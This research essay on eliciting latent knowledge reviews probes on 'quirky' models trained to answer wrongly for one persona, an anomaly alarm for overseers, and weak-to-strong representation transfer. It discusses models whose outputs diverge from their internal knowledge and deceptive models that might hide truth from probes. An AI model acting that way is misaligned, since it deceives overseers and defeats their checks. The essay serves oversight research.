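The choice of layer mattered because probes on middle layers usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which the probe's lead over chance was at least 95% of its lead at the best layer, measured on the same kind of question as the training data. If the best layer had an AUC of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the earliest layer with at least 0.88 would qualify. An overseer could apply this rule because it needs no labels for Bob's questions. The success of earlier layers also fits Christiano and colleagues'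 idea that a model computes what is true before it computes what to show people.

Another test is closer to training on flawed labels. Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts, then applied them to Alice's prompts. The models' output switched to Alice's correct answers but the probes' predictions did not, which suggests that the probes still tracked Bob's answers. The models therefore seem to represent both the correct answer and the flawed one whichever name is in the prompt, and the training labels determine which one a probe predicts.

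Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that doesn't require the right answers. They recorded the probes' scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern of scores was on new questions. With the best probes, the alarm distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUC of 0.95. So even if a probe's answer is unreliable, an overseer may be able to use a set of probes to tell when not to trust the model's output.

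### What the quirky models leave open

Mallen and colleagues show that a linear probe can still read the truth from a model's activations when the model outputs something else. Both routes need this to be possible. But they trained and tested each probe on the same model's activations, so the experiments don't test an activation map. No weaker model supplied the labels, so they don't test a weak supervisor either.

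The set-up may also make the truth unusually easy to find. Every quirky model learned to give correct answers for Alice, so its training kept those answers in use. A student trained only on a supervisor's flawed labels has no equivalent of Alice's prompts. Burns and colleagues' results suggest that the student's knowledge can still survive, since correct answers were easier to read linearly after fine-tuning on weak labels than before. But fine-tuning all the weights may make the truth harder to recover. When Mallen and colleagues did this instead of using LoRA, the best probe's share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

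Bob's errors are also simple, and the name in the prompt shows when they will occur, whereas a human supervisor's errors would be more varied and unmarked. In tests on Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts cut the average share recovered from 63% to 41%. Most of the drop came from the unsupervised methods, and the best probe's share fell only from 87% to 83%.

Researchers could reuse these models to test representation transfer directly. They could find the truth direction in a small Pythia model without the quirk, then carry it into a large quirky one using two maps, one fitted on Alice's prompts and the other on Bob's. On questions the small model can answer, the map fitted on Bob's prompts might work better, because the small model's activations would reflect the truth while the large model's output would not. That advantage should disappear on questions too hard for the small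 model.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later tested other ways of drawing out hidden knowledge in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, and the word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. Methods that read the model's activations recovered the word, but so did methods that used only its outputs. A test of representation transfer or weak-label fine-tuning should therefore check whether questioning the strong model works just as well.

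*Split Personality Training* (2026) is closer to fine-tuning because it trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, rather than a separate decoder to interpret its activations. *MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models among its benchmarks, but describes them as a set of 1,200 factual questions. That doesn't match Mallen and colleagues' 12 datasets, several of which are arithmetic, so comparing the two papers' scores would be risky.

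### Does transfer give independent evidence?

The argument for independence is that researchers don't fit the map to make the transferred direction work. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can be useful without being more accurate than existing sources, provided that its errors are different. Suppose a native probe and a transferred probe are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, that figure stays at 80%.

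In practice, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Both probes read the same strong model, and both may have picked up the same quirks from the same labelled examples. The two models may also have learned the same misconceptions from similar pretraining text.

The original reason for preferring a transferred vector was that a native one might fail in a deceptive model. The quirky models are weak evidence against that, since native probes trained on truthful prompts mostly kept working on untruthful ones. But those models only follow a rule attached to a name and don't try to hide anything from a probe, so a native vector could still fail in a model that does.

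A more basic problem is that nothing checks the map on questions the weak model can't follow. The usual test measures how well the map predicts the weak model's activations. If the weak model is wrong about a question and the map predicts its activations perfectly, the transferred probe gives the same wrong answer. On hard questions, a better score for the map can therefore mean that the probe imitates the weak model more closely. Without some correct answers, the overseer can't tell whether a disagreement between the transferred probe and the weak model comes from the strong model's better knowledge or from a failure of the map.

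Researchers could try to check the transfer in smaller steps, using a series of gradually stronger models. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, discusses a version in which each predictor gets a reporter that differs as little as possible from the previous one. Direct translation may be the simplest solution for the weakest predictor, and small changes might then preserve direct translation in the stronger predictors.

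The counterexample is a predictor that develops a completely new way to predict. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. One predictor might track every cell, while another tracks gliders, patterns that move across the grid. A stronger predictor could start by giving glider-based predictions a small weight alongside its cell-based ones. Its reporter would then need a complete translation of the glider-based predictions at once, however small their weight. If simulating a person were simpler than learning that translation, training could produce a reporter that translates the cell-based predictions and simulates a person for the rest. A series of activation maps might fail in a similar way, and the failure would barely affect the average fit while the new predictions had little weight.

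### No agreed test for the right concept

It isn't clear what would count as finding the right concept in the strong model. One possible test is whether the feature behaves like the weak model's feature on the same inputs, but this makes the weak model's mistakes part of the definition. Another is to have people decide which feature is right on inputs where the two disagree. That works only where people can judge, so it gives no guarantee about harder cases.

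Christiano and colleagues say that they cannot precisely specify what the correct translation should do, or even why one should exist. They raise the same problem for interpretability research, where people have to decide which of several interpretations of a network is correct. If a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, researchers can check it fairly easily. If the concept is a very complicated function of the whole network, the structure they hope to find may come from a flexible reporter instead of the network. A linear map is much less flexible, which reduces this danger, but it may be unable to express the correct translation.

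Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who believes that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI system that understands viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should probably say that miasma was present, because the person uses the word for whatever makes people ill together. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should say that miasma was not present, although the person might see the same pattern of illness. An activation map fitted on ordinary reports of illness would have little in its training data to separate the two cases. Christiano and colleagues consider the example borderline, since the person's idea of miasma is too vague to settle many questions. They concentrate on plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, for which the right answer is clear even when the method of finding it isn't.

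### Do stronger models represent things more alike?

Representation transfer would be more promising if models came to represent the world in similar ways as they improved. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that they do. It compares which inputs different models treat as close neighbours, and finds that more capable models agree more, even when one model processes images and the other text. But the agreement between image and text models was at most about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is strong or weak.

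In 2026, Gröger and colleagues found that making a network wider or deeper can by itself raise common similarity scores. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in the models' overall geometry disappeared, although agreement about close neighbours remained. That agreement isn't enough for a linear map between the models' representations. Bending a sheet of paper, for example, leaves each point with the same neighbours, but no linear map can flatten the sheet again.

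Even if Huh and colleagues are right, convergence among capable models would help most with maps between two strong models. Weak supervision needs a map from a weak model to a strong one, and their results suggest that a weak and a strong model are less alike than two strong ones. Christiano and colleagues also thought models might become harder to understand as they surpassed people. Weak-label fine-tuning doesn't require the two models to have similar representations, so it is the safer choice when a map fits poorly and people can label some examples reliably. If the map fits well and the weak model clearly represents the concept, a transferred probe is an easy second check.
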